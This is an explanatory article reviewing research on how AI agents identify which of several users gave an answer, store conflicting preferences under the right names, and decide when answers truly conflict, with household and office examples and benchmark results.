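# How AI agents learn preferences from several people who give conflicting answers

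## What changes when more than one person answers the agent's questions?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for people, such as booking a hotel, ordering groceries or drafting a report. Most of these tasks depend partly on the user's preferences. A request for a flight to Lisbon doesn't specify a seat or departure time, and if the agent guesses wrong, the user has to redo the work. Preference learning here means that an agent learns such preferences from the people it serves while it is serving them. It differs from the training that shapes a language model before release, in which developers use ratings from large numbers of people who may never use the agent.

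Much of the research on learning during use has assumed that the agent serves one person. In a household or a team, people who share an agent give it different answers to the same question. The agent has to keep each person's answers separate, but it still has to cook one dinner or send one report for the whole group.

### Learning from one person

An agent asks a clarifying question when a request leaves open something that would change what it does. The answer goes into the agent's preference memory, a record of what people have said they want, which the agent consults in later tasks. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents nearly the simplest version of this loop. Suppose a user asks a household robot for her favourite drink, and both Coke and Sprite are on the table. The robot searches its memory for a relevant note. The first time,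 it finds none, so it asks, gets the answer "Coke", writes a short note and fetches the Coke. The next time, it finds the note and skips the question. If her taste has changed in the meantime, she corrects the robot after the mistake and it rewrites the note.

Liang and colleagues tried this on fetching and placing objects for 40 simulated users, each a language model playing a character with deliberately odd tastes that agents could not guess from common sense. After a learning period, the agents had to work from memory without feedback. An agent with no memory chose correctly in 32.3% of tasks, while one that could ask beforehand, accept corrections afterwards and remember both reached 70.5%. The researchers then changed the characters' tastes, let the agents practise again and repeated the test. An agent that could ask but could not learn from corrections fell from 54.1% in the first test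 to 35.7% in the second, where the agent with no memory scored 44.8%. Its notes were out of date, but having them led it to treat the requests as clear and stop asking.

The gains look smaller over a longer acquaintance, at least on harder work. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) had agents help 100 simulated users through 20 problem-solving sessions each. Every user had three preferences about how the agent should work with them, such as a wish for key takeaways at the end. With the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, memory raised the share of problems solved from 41.78% to 46.38%. It also reduced how often users had to restate a preference by roughly a third, from 2.98 to 1.96 times per session. With a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, memory made problem-solving slightly worse until the researchers trained the model to write better notes. A study with human participants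 pointed the same way as the main result, but it had only 19 people and three sessions.

Asking questions helps an agent when a request is vague. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made precise software-repair requests vague and trained agents to find the functions that needed changing. Letting the agent ask the user questions raised its F1 score from 44.11 to 64.50. F1 combines the share of the right functions that the agent finds with the share of its picks that are right.

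Answering each question takes the user some effort. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which asking a question lowers the score by 0.15 and the answer raises it by 0.05 on every task that uses it. Asking therefore loses 0.10 on a single task but gains 0.05 over four tasks if the agent remembers the answer. In the paper's simulations, which ran ten tasks for each of 180 users, an agent that asked about everything had a net score of 4.918, well below the 6.289 of an agent that asked nothing. A rule that asks when the current task alone justifies it scored 6.664, and the paper's selective method scored slightly higher, at 6.755. Most of a stored answer's benefit therefore comes from reuse, so it is important that the agent reuses it for the right person.

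In practice, agents rarely ask clarifying questions, and the questions they do ask are often poor. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models of 2026, asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of information-finding cases (23.0% and 11.8%). Of the 609 questions the models asked altogether, 24% were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already stated. Agents therefore don't yet question even one user well, and having several people answer adds further difficulties.

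### A household of three

Ana, Ben and Chloe share a dinner-planning agent. Every week it asks them "spicy or mild?" and cooks one pot. Ana likes spicy food; Ben and Chloe like mild.

All three are principals. A principal is a person on whose behalf the agent acts and whose wishes count in their own right, not only as information. Ben is just an informant when the agent asks him whether there is any chilli left in the cupboard, but when it asks how hot he wants his dinner, his answer is a wish that the agent should take into account. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that earlier systems with several users largely treated the additional people as informants and continued to serve one person's objective.

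*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, uses the term "single-user assumption" for the habit of designing assistants to organise information and authority around one primary user. In preference learning, this amounts to several separate assumptions, none of which holds in the household.

An agent built for one user can treat every request as coming from that person. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, which involved several people, every request was labelled with the identity of the person who made it, and the agent kept separate notes for each person. Requests to a tablet on a kitchen wall may have no such label. Chen and colleagues found reports of shared assistants in homes, care settings and vehicles that attached one person's history to another and personalised accordingly. There is little evidence on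 homes, however. Of the 118 distinct risks that the reviewers extracted from the literature, 6 concerned households and families, compared with 31 for companies and other organisations.

The agent also assumes that all the answers reflect one set of preferences. Suppose it receives the answers "spicy", "mild" and "mild" from a household in one week and records all three under "the user". A model built for one person will treat them as noisy reports of a single taste and estimate that the user wants mild food about two-thirds of the time. This describes nobody in the house, because Ana wants spicy food every week and the other two never do. More answers will only make the agent more confident in the wrong description.

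When an agent learns from one person, it makes sense for a newer answer to replace an older one, since people change their minds. In the memory that Liang and colleagues built, a new note that closely resembles an existing one triggers a merge, and the merged text overwrites the old. If Ana and Ben share one set of notes, this can erase a preference that still holds. Ana answers in week one, and the note reads "prefers spicy dinners". Ben answers in week two, and the note now reads "prefers mild dinners". The agent then chooses dinner based on the latest answer and has no record of Ana's preference, although she hasn't changed it.

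The mathematical guarantee behind the one-person design also stops being useful when the agent mistakes two people for one. Liang and colleagues prove a bound for tasks in which the agent's information leaves no ambiguity. If a user's preferences change at most *K* times over *T* tasks, an agent that corrects its memory after the first error following each change makes, on average, a number of mistakes at most proportional to *K*. For one person *K* is small, so the bound keeps mistakes low. But if Ana and Ben take turns at the tablet and the agent treats them as one user, that user's preferences seem to change every week. *K* is then about as large as *T*, and the bound allows a mistake at every dinner. Keeping separate notes for each person makes the bound useful again, provided the agent can tell Ana from Ben.

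### One "user" in the chat format

Part of the difficulty comes from the format in which a language model receives a conversation, a layer below the agent's memory. This format divides text into messages and gives each one a role. Yang and colleagues describe the usual roles: one for the instructions of whoever runs the system, one for the user and one for the assistant. Ana, Ben and Chloe have no roles of their own, so a developer who wants the model to read all three usually puts their words in one user message, with a name before each contribution. A format could instead give each person a distinct role, but the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested did not.

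OpenAI's developer reference lists an optional name field to help the model tell apart participants who share a role. In a forum post, *Clarification on missing name field in Responses API*, a developer complains that a newer OpenAI interface dropped the field, though this is one developer's account and not a company statement. Anthropic says in its documentation that it trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, and that its interface combines consecutive user turns into one.

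A model can still read name labels, and a capable one may read them well. But a label is ordinary text, and the word "Ben" before "mild" doesn't verify that Ben said it. Training also favours a single user because, as Yang and colleagues note, developers typically reduce human preferences to a single reward score, which doesn't record Ana's satisfaction separately from Ben's.

Accurate records would not be enough either. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group chats, starts from the observation that such an assistant must give a single response based on information that members hold separately, revise over time or dispute. Earlier tests of group memory mostly asked who said what, and an agent could answer that perfectly for Ana, Ben and Chloe without being able to decide what to cook.

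### Two unknowns in one formula

A little notation helps to show what is missing. Number the people from 1 to N, and let *a* stand for an action the agent could take. Person *i*'s utility, written Uᵢ(a), is a number that measures how well action *a* serves that person by his or her own lights. The weight wᵢ, which is zero or more, sets how much person *i* counts in the decision. The agent chooses the action *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

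w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

Yang and colleagues use this form, but the agent may pick only actions that follow the rules on privacy and authority.

Let Ana, Ben and Chloe be persons 1, 2 and 3, each with a utility of 1 for the dinner they like and 0 for the other. A spicy dinner then scores w₁ and a mild one scores w₂ + w₃. With equal weights of 1, mild wins by 2 to 1. If Ana's weight is 3 and the others keep theirs, spicy wins by 3 to 2, even though all three people have given the same answers.

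The agent can learn each person's utility. It can ask Ben again, watch what he leaves on his plate, and gradually separate a dislike of hot food from one bad evening. But it can't learn the weights this way, because nothing Ana says about her own taste bears on how much that taste should count against Ben's. If every number in Ana's utility were doubled, she would still make all the same choices for herself, so her choices can't reveal the doubling. In the weighted sum, however, doubling those numbers has the same effect as doubling her weight.

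The agent could ask the three of them what weights they consider fair, and often it should. But they may disagree about that too, and then the agent needs a way to combine their views on fairness. It might instead infer the weights from how the household has settled dinner in the past. That would recover the weights the household has used, but it wouldn't show whether they should still apply. If Ben has always given way, for example, the family might not want an agent to make that arrangement permanent.

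Someone therefore has to choose the weights. In their benchmark, Muses-Bench, Yang and colleagues use weights that are set in advance "rather than elicited or learned", and they leave more general ways of combining preferences to future work. Using a weighted sum is also a choice. Ana, Ben and Chloe could instead agree to take turns, or to protect whoever would mind the dinner most, and neither rule amounts to finding the right fixed weights for tonight. All three are decision rules, meaning stated methods by which the agent turns several people's preferences into one action.

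In an office, a manager and two engineers share an agent that compiles a weekly report, and it asks each of them how long the report should be. The manager wants one page, and both engineers want three. As in the household, two people disagree with one. Yet many people who would happily let Ben and Chloe outvote Ana would hesitate to let the engineers outvote the manager, and others would first want to know who reads the report. The answers split the same way in both cases, so whatever justifies a different outcome must come from something other than the answers.

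For either group, the agent has four tasks. It must identify who gave each answer and remember this. It must recognise whether different answers conflict, since it can sometimes follow both. When it doesn't know enough, it must ask the right person, who may not be the one who answers most readily. When the answers do conflict, it must decide what to do using a rule that somebody has chosen.

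## How does the agent know whose answer it heard, and keep it under the right name?

Suppose a kitchen speaker asks how spicy next week's dinner should be, and Ben answers "mild". Before his answer can affect a meal, the agent has to recognise that Ben said it, turn it into a preference, store that preference, and find it again when someone asks what to cook. Attribution means linking the answer to Ben and keeping that link through all of these stages. If the agent loses the link early, the later stages will still run, but with an answer under the wrong name or no name at all.

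### Identifying the speaker

When each person answers from their own phone, the agent can simply take the name from the login. It misidentifies people only when Chloe answers on Ana's phone or the whole household shares one login on a tablet. In a group chat, the chat service records which account sent each message and can pass the name on as a label. The agent must then keep the label attached whenever it processes the message, such as when it summarises a long conversation. Even with labels, it can confuse people when two members share a first name or one of them changes a nickname.

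A smart speaker often has only a person's voice to identify them by. Systems that recognise voices use a neural network to convert a recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person. *AFA* (Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. The assistant compares each new voiceprint with its stored ones. If one is similar enough, the assistant opens that person's memory, which holds a profile and a conversation history. Otherwise it registers a new user.

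To test how much separate memories help, the researchers had 15 pairs of simulated users ask 300 questions in all, with the users in each pair taking turns. They then checked which user's profile each response matched more closely, after correcting for the topic of the question. When GPT-4o had one mixed history and no profiles, only 35.7% of its responses matched the person who had asked more closely, below the 50% expected by chance. One user, a rock fan, asked about clothing style and got a response about pastel hair and floral make-up, because the other user had been discussing hair dye for Easter. The share rose to 60.3% with a separate history and profile for each person, and to 61.3% when the assistant also updated the profiles after every turn.

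Al-Ratrout and colleagues credit nearly all of this gain to knowing who is speaking, but their comparison doesn't isolate that, because the weaker condition lacked both the profiles and the identification. When they had the assistant build profiles from scratch, it reached only 41% after 20 turns, so much of the gain seems to come from having a good profile at the start. The experiment also assumed correct identification. The researchers tested voice recognition separately on 50 synthetic clips from five artificial voices, and it got every one right, but recognizing voices in a noisy kitchen is harder.

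### Why a wrong identification lasts

Mishearing a word may affect only one dinner, but a mistake about who spoke changes the agent's memory itself, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Voiceprints to User Entities*. Suppose Ben has a cold and the agent mistakes him for a stranger. It creates a fourth profile, and from then on it splits his answers between the new profile and the old one. Neither profile describes him fully, and if the agent later counts one vote per profile, Ben gets two. If the agent mistakes him for Ana instead, it saves his "mild" in her profile. It will then use his answer when it serves Ana, and it may tell her other things that Ben said in private.

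A designer chooses how similar two voiceprints must be to count as the same person. With a stricter threshold, the agent confuses fewer people with each other but more often fails to recognize someone it has heard before. No threshold removes both errors, partly because voices and recording conditions vary. Zhang and colleagues used recordings of 373 people made over 90 days, with a follow-up about a year later for 118 of them. They stored each person's first recording and set the threshold so that about 2% of other people's recordings would pass. The system rejected 29.8% of recordings from the right person within a day and 55.6% after about a year. A stronger voice model made far fewer errors, but its rejection rate also rose over time, from 5.19% to 12.96%.

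One remedy is to let the stored voiceprint change along with the voice. The system can keep a running average for each person. If *c* is the current average, *n* the number of recordings matched to that person so far and *e* the new voiceprint, the updated average is

(n × c + e) / (n + 1)

This can make one error lead to more. Once a recording of Ben gets into Ana's average, the average moves towards Ben's voice, and his next recording matches it more easily. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two thresholds on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. The system accepts that Ana is speaking and stores what she says at 0.489 or above, but it updates her voiceprint only at 0.58 or above.

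To see how these choices affect memory, they turned ten long written conversations, each between two people, into synthetic speech. They used three sets of voices and simulated changes of room, microphone and background noise. The system then heard 4,113 first-person questions, so it had to recognise the asker before looking anything up. A response counted as correct only if the system had opened the right person's memory.

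| How the stored voiceprint changes | Profiles per real person | Correct responses | Times the system opened the wrong person's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.8 | 60.2% | 1 |
| Averages in every matched recording | 3.6 | 70.2% | 115 |
| Averages in close matches only | 3.7 | 71.8% | 0 |
| Keeps every matched recording | 2.6 | 72.4% | 116 |

With an unchanging voiceprint, the system mistook a known person for a new one in only 2% of turns, but each mistake left a permanent extra profile. After several hundred turns, a conversation between two people had produced nearly 14 profiles on average. The method that kept every recording gave the highest share of correct responses, but it also opened the wrong person's memory 116 times. Using two thresholds avoided those intrusions and lowered the share of correct responses by less than one percentage point.

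The zero in the table doesn't rule out mixed profiles, because the researchers classify a profile by the person whose voice created it. A profile that began as Ana's still counts as hers after it picks up some of Ben's answers. The system also can't correct what it has already written to the wrong profile. In a harder test with four voices, two pairs of speakers shared names but had conflicting life stories. The two-threshold method again opened no wrong profile, but the conversations were synthetic and nobody talked over anyone else.

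Answers to clarifying questions are also hard to attribute because they tend to be short. Under the simulated recording changes, the two-threshold system identified the speaker correctly in 99.10% of turns of two seconds or more, but in only 77.38% of turns between one and two seconds. An answer like "Mild" takes less than a second to say, and only 13 of the 17,644 turns in this test were that short, too few to show how well the system would identify the speaker.

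### Turning the answer into a preference

An agent that is unsure who spoke can wait before storing the answer. *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a tentative interpretation becomes stored information, a plan or a request that the system may carry out. Until then, the agent can revise its guess about who spoke and what they meant. It could quickly ask "Was that Ben?", whereas repairing the memory months later would require someone to work out which entries were wrong.

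Once the agent has the speaker's name, a language model usually reads the exchange and writes a short note about it. An answer like "mild" is unclear without the question, so the model has to combine the two into something like "Ben prefers mild dinners". It may drop a condition, such as "on work nights", or turn a request for one evening into a lasting preference.

The model also has to distinguish the speaker from the person the statement is about. If Ben says "Ana can't stand coriander", the model should file the note under Ana and record Ben as the source. If it files the note under Ben, the agent will leave coriander out of his food and put it in hers. The source is worth recording because if Ana says she likes coriander, her word should outweigh Ben's.

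Memory software often attributes an answer to the wrong person. *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tested this with simulated chats from 43 groups of friends, relatives, neighbours and hobbyists, with 4 to 30 members each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the chats, and a human reviewed all 1,031 questions about them. One multiple-choice category involved identifying who had expressed a view that could plausibly have come from either of two members. Four open-source memory frameworks scored between 0.25 and 0.46 out of 1 in this category. A direct search of the original messages, with the same language model choosing the answer, scored 0.82.

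The original messages included their senders' names, but the frameworks lost much of that information when they condensed the chats into notes. Owolabi then built a prototype called Subject-Mem, which files each fact under the person it describes, and it scored 0.78. An agent can therefore condense a conversation and keep most of the attribution, as long as the software stores each fact with the person it describes.

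### Storing conflicting answers

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) identifies two storage designs that memory software has carried over from the one-user setting and that fail in groups. One uses the user ID only to keep databases separate. The other resolves a contradiction by overwriting the older entry.

Suppose Ana answers "spicy" and Ben answers "mild". If each person has a separate database, the agent stores each answer under the right name. When Ana asks "What shall we cook tonight?", the agent searches her database and suggests a hot curry. When Ben asks the same question an hour later, the agent searches his and suggests a mild stew. The agent never discovers the disagreement, because no search returns both answers. Separate databases suit Ben's private messages, but the agent can't plan a shared meal from one person's database.

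If Ana and Ben share a store where new answers overwrite old ones, Ben's answer erases Ana's, as in the earlier example of merged notes. Keeping both entries without names or dates wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent couldn't tell whether "the user prefers spicy dinners" and "the user prefers mild dinners" came from one person who changed their mind or two people who disagree.

Some systems combine the two designs. Al-Ratrout and colleagues' assistant keeps a separate profile for each person and, within a profile, replaces an old entry when a new one contradicts it. This works well when Ana changes her mind. But if the assistant mistakes Ben's voice for Ana's, it replaces her "spicy" with his "mild", and improving its voice recognition later won't recover her answer.

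Software can also mix people up at this stage, even when every message had the right name. Graphiti, one of the four frameworks in SocialMemBench, merges mentions of people into shared entries, and Owolabi attributes its poor results in groups of 15 or more to mistaken merges. It scored zero on questions about members who had left their group, but there were only ten such questions.

A more useful record has enough detail to show whether one person changed their mind or different people disagree. For example, a few days after her first answer, Ana might ask for something mild because she has a toothache.

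| Speaker | Topic | Answer | Condition | Date | Source message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Heat of dinner | Spicy | None given | 5 October | "Spicy, please" |
| Ben | Heat of dinner | Mild | None given | 6 October | "Mild for me" |
| Ana | Heat of dinner | Mild | While her tooth hurts | 12 October | "Mild for now, I've got toothache" |

The topic lets the agent find all three answers together, and the speaker's name shows that the first two come from different people. The dates put Ana's answers in order. Because the third answer has a condition, it doesn't replace the first, and "spicy" applies again once her tooth is better. The source message lets Ana check what she said. If Chloe actually had the toothache, the agent can correct the name on one row without changing the others.

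*SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stores similar records. Each has a source (the person who supplied the information) and an owner (the person it concerns), so Ben's remark about coriander has Ben as source and Ana as owner. Each record also has a time, a link to the original message, and a field that marks it as personal or shared by the group. When something changes, the system adds a new record and links it to the one it supersedes, so the agent can look up either the current state or the whole history.

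Smart-home devices need less detail. Trail, a system that runs entirely inside the home, stores preferences separately for each user. *TRAIL* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) defines a preference as a device setting with a preferred value and, optionally, a situation, such as the bedroom light at 40% for reading. When a user says "set the bedroom light to my usual, I'm reading", Trail finds the record for that situation and fills in 40%. If it can't work out what to store, it asks and leaves the memory unchanged.

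In simulated conversations in 100 homes, Trail correctly handled 75.6% of the requests that depended on earlier turns. A fine-tuned language model of the same size, with the full conversation in its prompt, handled 42.5% correctly. But each conversation had only one user, so the experiment doesn't show how well Masood and colleagues' separate records work when Ana and Ben each have a "usual" setting for the same lamp.

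### Finding the right person's answer again

A memory soon grows too large to read in full for every task, so the agent searches it and reads the few entries that seem most relevant. In a group, the right entries depend on who is asking. "Make my usual" requires only the speaker's answer, while "What shall we cook?" requires everyone's, including Chloe's, even if she answered only once, in March. A search that ranks entries only by relevance can return only those from whoever talks most, a problem discussed in a later section.

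GroupMemBench tests this stage using simulated workplace chats from technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing, with 30,000 messages in each field and 6 to 18 participants. For each message, a program first chose the author, the stage of the project and the message to reply to. GPT-5 then wrote the text to suit the author's role and manner. To make the chats less tidy, the researchers had about a quarter of the replies object to an earlier point and put a subtle mistake in about 5% of the messages. Some teams also reversed a decision partway through a project.

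Every question comes from a particular member of the chat, and the right answer can depend on which one. Some questions use "I" or "my", so the agent has to know who is asking. Others use terms that vary with the asker's role. For example, an engineer may write "PPO", the name of a training method, where a manager writes "alignment". The remaining questions are about decisions that changed, dates, facts scattered over several messages, and things nobody mentioned. For the last kind, the agent should admit that it doesn't know.

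Yang, Lai and colleagues kept a question only if a search-based agent failed to answer it. If the agent succeeded, they made the question harder and tried again. They then compared three search methods with five memory systems. GPT-5 wrote all the answers, and the systems that condensed or reorganised the chats beforehand used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to do so. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

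| System | Scattered facts | Changed decisions | Ambiguous terms | "I" questions | Dates | Not mentioned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Search methods* | | | | | | | |
| BM25 (keywords) | 40.1 | 25.2 | 14.2 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 78.0 | 43.2 |
| Search by meaning | 36.3 | 23.4 | 21.7 | 46.9 | 32.7 | 75.2 | 38.0 |
| GraphRAG | 12.1 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 67.0 | 20.6 |
| *Memory systems* | | | | | | | |
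| Mem0 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 25.7 |
| MemGPT | 22.5 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 28.6 | 12.4 | 78.0 | 28.2 |
| A-Mem | 35.2 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 46.9 | 23.5 | 67.9 | 35.1 |
| HippoRAG | 39.6 | 27.1 | 30.2 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 39.7 |
| Hindsight | 42.3 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 77.1 | 46.0 |

The best system, Hindsight, averaged 46.0%. BM25, an old method that ranks messages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, averaged 43.2% and beat four of the five memory systems. Building BM25's index costs almost nothing, while preparing each field's messages cost between $0.31 and $51.04 with the other systems in the cost comparison.

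No system correctly answered more than 27.1% of the questions about changed decisions. Mem0 did worst, at 4.7%, because it added new statements next to obsolete ones without working out which still held. Hindsight combines related notes from different messages, which helped with scattered facts and ambiguous terms. According to the researchers, the same process also kept old decisions after the group had dropped them.

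Most errors came from the search, which failed to find the message with the answer for 41% to 79% of the questions, depending on the system. For another 7% to 24%, GPT-5 received the right message but still answered wrongly. Ambiguous terms were the exception, since accuracy on them mostly stayed below 40% even when the search succeeded.

This suggests that a better language model at the answering stage would fix only the smaller part of the problem. Zheng and colleagues later ran several of these systems with a newer model, GPT-5.6-luna, using it both to build the memories and to answer the questions. On GroupMemBench, Mem0 got 20.3%, A-Mem 26.6% and HippoRAG 27.1%, all still below BM25's 46.2%.

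These scores don't show how often an agent would fail in an ordinary office. The benchmark leaves out every question that the search-based agent could answer, which lowers all the scores and may disadvantage systems that search in a similar way. GPT-5 wrote the chats, answered the questions and judged the answers, although the researchers checked some of its judgements against human ones.

Yang, Lai and colleagues built each question in the changed-decisions category around a documented change in a group's decision, such as a new deadline, so the latest decision should replace the old one. Ana's and Ben's tastes, however, should both stay on record. The 27.1% score is therefore weak evidence about whether a system can keep two people's tastes apart, although the paper introduces the category as a test of whether a system can maintain incompatible preferences across users. The "I" questions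 come closer to testing this, and the best score on them was 46.9%, achieved by both A-Mem and a plain search by meaning. The reported percentages fit a total of just 49 such questions, so small differences between systems mean little.

### Individual answers and group decisions

A household also reaches agreements. Suppose the three of them settle on mild dinners from Monday to Thursday, and Ana says that's fine but she'll miss the chilli. If the agent stores only "the family eats mild food on weekdays", it has no record that Ana gave way, which matters when she eats alone or the family reconsiders. The agent also needs to store the agreement alongside the three individual tastes, or it may reopen a settled question every week.

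SocialMemBench tests both kinds of memory. Its questions about group decisions include who disagreed with the outcome, and its questions about norms cover whether a group's usual practice applies to a particular member. Owolabi built a second prototype, SMG, which stores dissent as an explicit link between a person and a decision. It scored 0.70 on group decisions, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for the four frameworks and 0.66 for a model that read the whole chat. On norms it scored 0.46, barely above the best framework's 0.44 and well below the whole-chat model's 0.59. Recording dissent seems to help an agent recall who objected, but exceptions to a norm remain difficult.

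Across all nine categories of question, the four frameworks scored between 0.12 and 0.18. SMG scored 0.214 and Subject-Mem 0.321, while searching the original messages scored 0.346 and reading the whole chat 0.370. The scores are low partly because Owolabi used a small older model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer the questions so that strong reasoning wouldn't hide gaps in the memory. With other models, the frameworks still trailed.

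SpeakerMem-R1, by Zheng and colleagues, keeps both individual and group records. For each person, it stores their own facts and opinions separately from what others have observed about them. For the group, it stores events, decisions, and norms with their exceptions. It also keeps every original message. To answer a question about everyone, it goes through the list of members and searches for each one. If it finds nothing for Chloe, it leaves her row visibly empty, so the agent won't mistake her missing answer for indifference.

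In tests with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SpeakerMem-R1 answered 47.9% of GroupMemBench's questions correctly, against 44.6% for BM25 keyword search. On SocialMemBench it reached 69.2%, against 56.8% for A-Mem, the best competing memory system. These two results come from different settings, because an extra search step that helped on GroupMemBench lowered accuracy on SocialMemBench to 64.9%. The advantage over keyword search also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6-luna, SpeakerMem-R1 scored 42.7% on GroupMemBench, below BM25's 46.2%. In a separate comparison, removing either the original messages or the structured records reduced accuracy on every group benchmark the researchers used, which is a good reason to keep both.

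These tests also qualify Owolabi's finding that memory software does worse than a search of the original messages. On SocialMemBench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, A-Mem and HippoRAG, which Owolabi hadn't tested, scored 56.8% and 55.9%, while a direct search by meaning scored 38.1%. Processing a chat in advance can evidently help, depending on how the software does it, but it may not be necessary for a small group. SocialMemBench's chats average about 7,000 tokens per group, short enough for a current model to read in full. This approach scored 69.4%, about the same as SpeakerMem-R1's best result. The model couldn't read GroupMemBench's much longer chats in full.

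Writing structured records doesn't require a large model either, which helps a household that wants to keep its memory at home. Zheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write them. The training score gave a weight of 0.8 to the records' average quality across people and 0.2 to the quality for whoever had the worst records, so the model couldn't get the highest score by recording only the talkative members carefully. On 305 questions about groups it hadn't trained on, accuracy rose from 57.4% before this stage of training to 68.2%. When a much larger model wrote the records, accuracy was 71.5%.

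All of this assumes a reliable list of members and correct information about who said what. A work chat in which everyone has an account mostly meets that condition, though Zheng and colleagues list aliases and membership changes among the remaining difficulties. A smart speaker in a noisy kitchen may mistake Ben's voice for Ana's, and then even a careful record will have his answer under her name, with a date and a source message. If the agent also stores how closely the voice matched, it can at least find the doubtful entries later and ask about them.

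## When do two different answers really conflict?

Suppose the agent has stored Ana's "spicy" and Ben's "mild" under the right names. The answers differ, but Ana and Ben may still want compatible things. Their wishes conflict in given circumstances only if no dinner would satisfy both of them in those circumstances. The agent can learn little from a one-word answer about which other dinners would satisfy that person, or what circumstances the person had in mind.

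### Six explanations for different answers

Two different answers are compatible when each person can have what they want separately. If Ana takes her coffee black and Ben takes milk, the agent can order one of each. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory shared among several users and agents, gives each simulated user a preferred filename, date format and section order for summary documents. These are personal preferences as long as everyone gets their own document, and the agent only has to remember who prefers what.

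When Ana and Ben eat dinner from one pot, how spicy to make it is a shared decision. If Ana wants it spicy and Ben can't eat spicy food, the agent can't satisfy both. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without experiments, suggests that a home assistant could point out the disagreement, propose a compromise that is easy to undo, or follow a rule the household has already agreed on. Something as small as a bottle of chilli sauce can mean the decision no longer has to be shared, because Ana can add it to her own plate.

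People also leave out conditions. Ana may have answered with weekends in mind, while Ben was thinking of work nights. The agent should find out whether this difference explains the conflict and, if so, store each answer with its condition. Keeping preferences tied to their conditions is difficult even with one user. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that every memory system it tested mixed up some of a user's preferences for work and private life. *PairPref* (2026) tests this skill with pairs of cases that have the same preference and request and differ only in the situation. The assistant should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other.

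Sometimes two people give different answers because they understand the question differently. If Ana takes "spicy" to mean chilli and Ben takes it to mean any strong seasoning, they could give opposite answers even though they enjoy the same stew. The agent should ask again in concrete terms, for instance by naming two dishes that everyone has eaten.

Both answers may come from the same person. Ana liked hot food in spring but no longer does. The agent has lost the names or created a second profile for her, so it treats her answers as coming from two people who disagree. It should correct the record and use her newer answer.

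Finally, the question may be about a fact or a permission rather than anyone's wishes. If Ana says the sauce contains peanuts and Ben says it doesn't, the agent should check the label. If a team disagrees about whether it may send its report to a client, the person responsible for client data should decide, whatever the others would like. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) has a separate category for questions of fact, which an agent should answer without using stored preferences.

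A majority doesn't settle a question of fact either. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop owner who wants to know whether her bank account is a business account. Two bank employees have told her it is, but her accountant has a printed summary that classifies it as personal. The right response is to ask the bank for a written statement.

### A change of mind or a disagreement

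A newer answer from Ana replaces her old one if both are about the same thing under the same conditions, but an answer from Ben never replaces hers, however recent it is.

Software for a single user does not need this distinction. *MAESTRO* (2026), a system that adapts an app's screens to the user, updates a stored preference whenever a new one conflicts with it. *AlpsBench* (2026), a personalisation benchmark, likewise treats resolving a preference conflict as updating outdated memories. In a shared record, either approach causes the overwriting described earlier.

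The agent can't keep every answer in force, because people's preferences change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 long-running patterns of preference in real user activity and found that they shifted over time. When it tested whether models would drop an expired preference, the best system still used the outdated one 25.7% of the time.

A person's latest statement isn't always the right one to use. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes among true updates, later false statements that shouldn't overwrite stable facts, and preferences that hold under different conditions. Some people also go back and forth. Yang, Xu and colleagues describe a retired accountant who repeatedly starts logging every expense and then gives up, after about three weeks, then two weeks, then ten days. His current behavior is a poor guide to what he will keep up next month.

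These distinctions all concern a single user. When Ana and Ben disagree, both answers can be current and sincere and apply under the same conditions.

### A test for a real conflict

The agent can rule out the other explanations in order:

1. Check that the speakers differ. If both answers came from one person, compare their dates and conditions.
2. Check that the outcome is shared. If it isn't, follow both answers. If it is, make sure the question is about what people want, and take a matter of fact or policy to whoever can settle it.
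3. Look for a condition, or a reading of the question, under which one action satisfies everyone.
4. If there is none, treat the answers as in conflict and turn to a decision rule, the subject of a later section.

The first two checks often need only the agent's records, while the third may require another question, so this order avoids some interruptions.

The third check is easy to get wrong, because an agent can nearly always invent a condition that fits two answers. Suppose Ana was talking about weekends and Ben about weeknights:

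| | Weeknights | Weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Unknown | Spicy |
| Ben | Mild | Unknown |

The rule "mild on weeknights, spicy at weekends" fits everything the agent knows, but it satisfies both people only if Ana is content with mild food on weeknights and Ben with spicy food at weekends. The agent should ask Ana and Ben whether they are. If Ana wants spicy food on weeknights too, she and Ben have a real conflict on those nights, though perhaps not at weekends.

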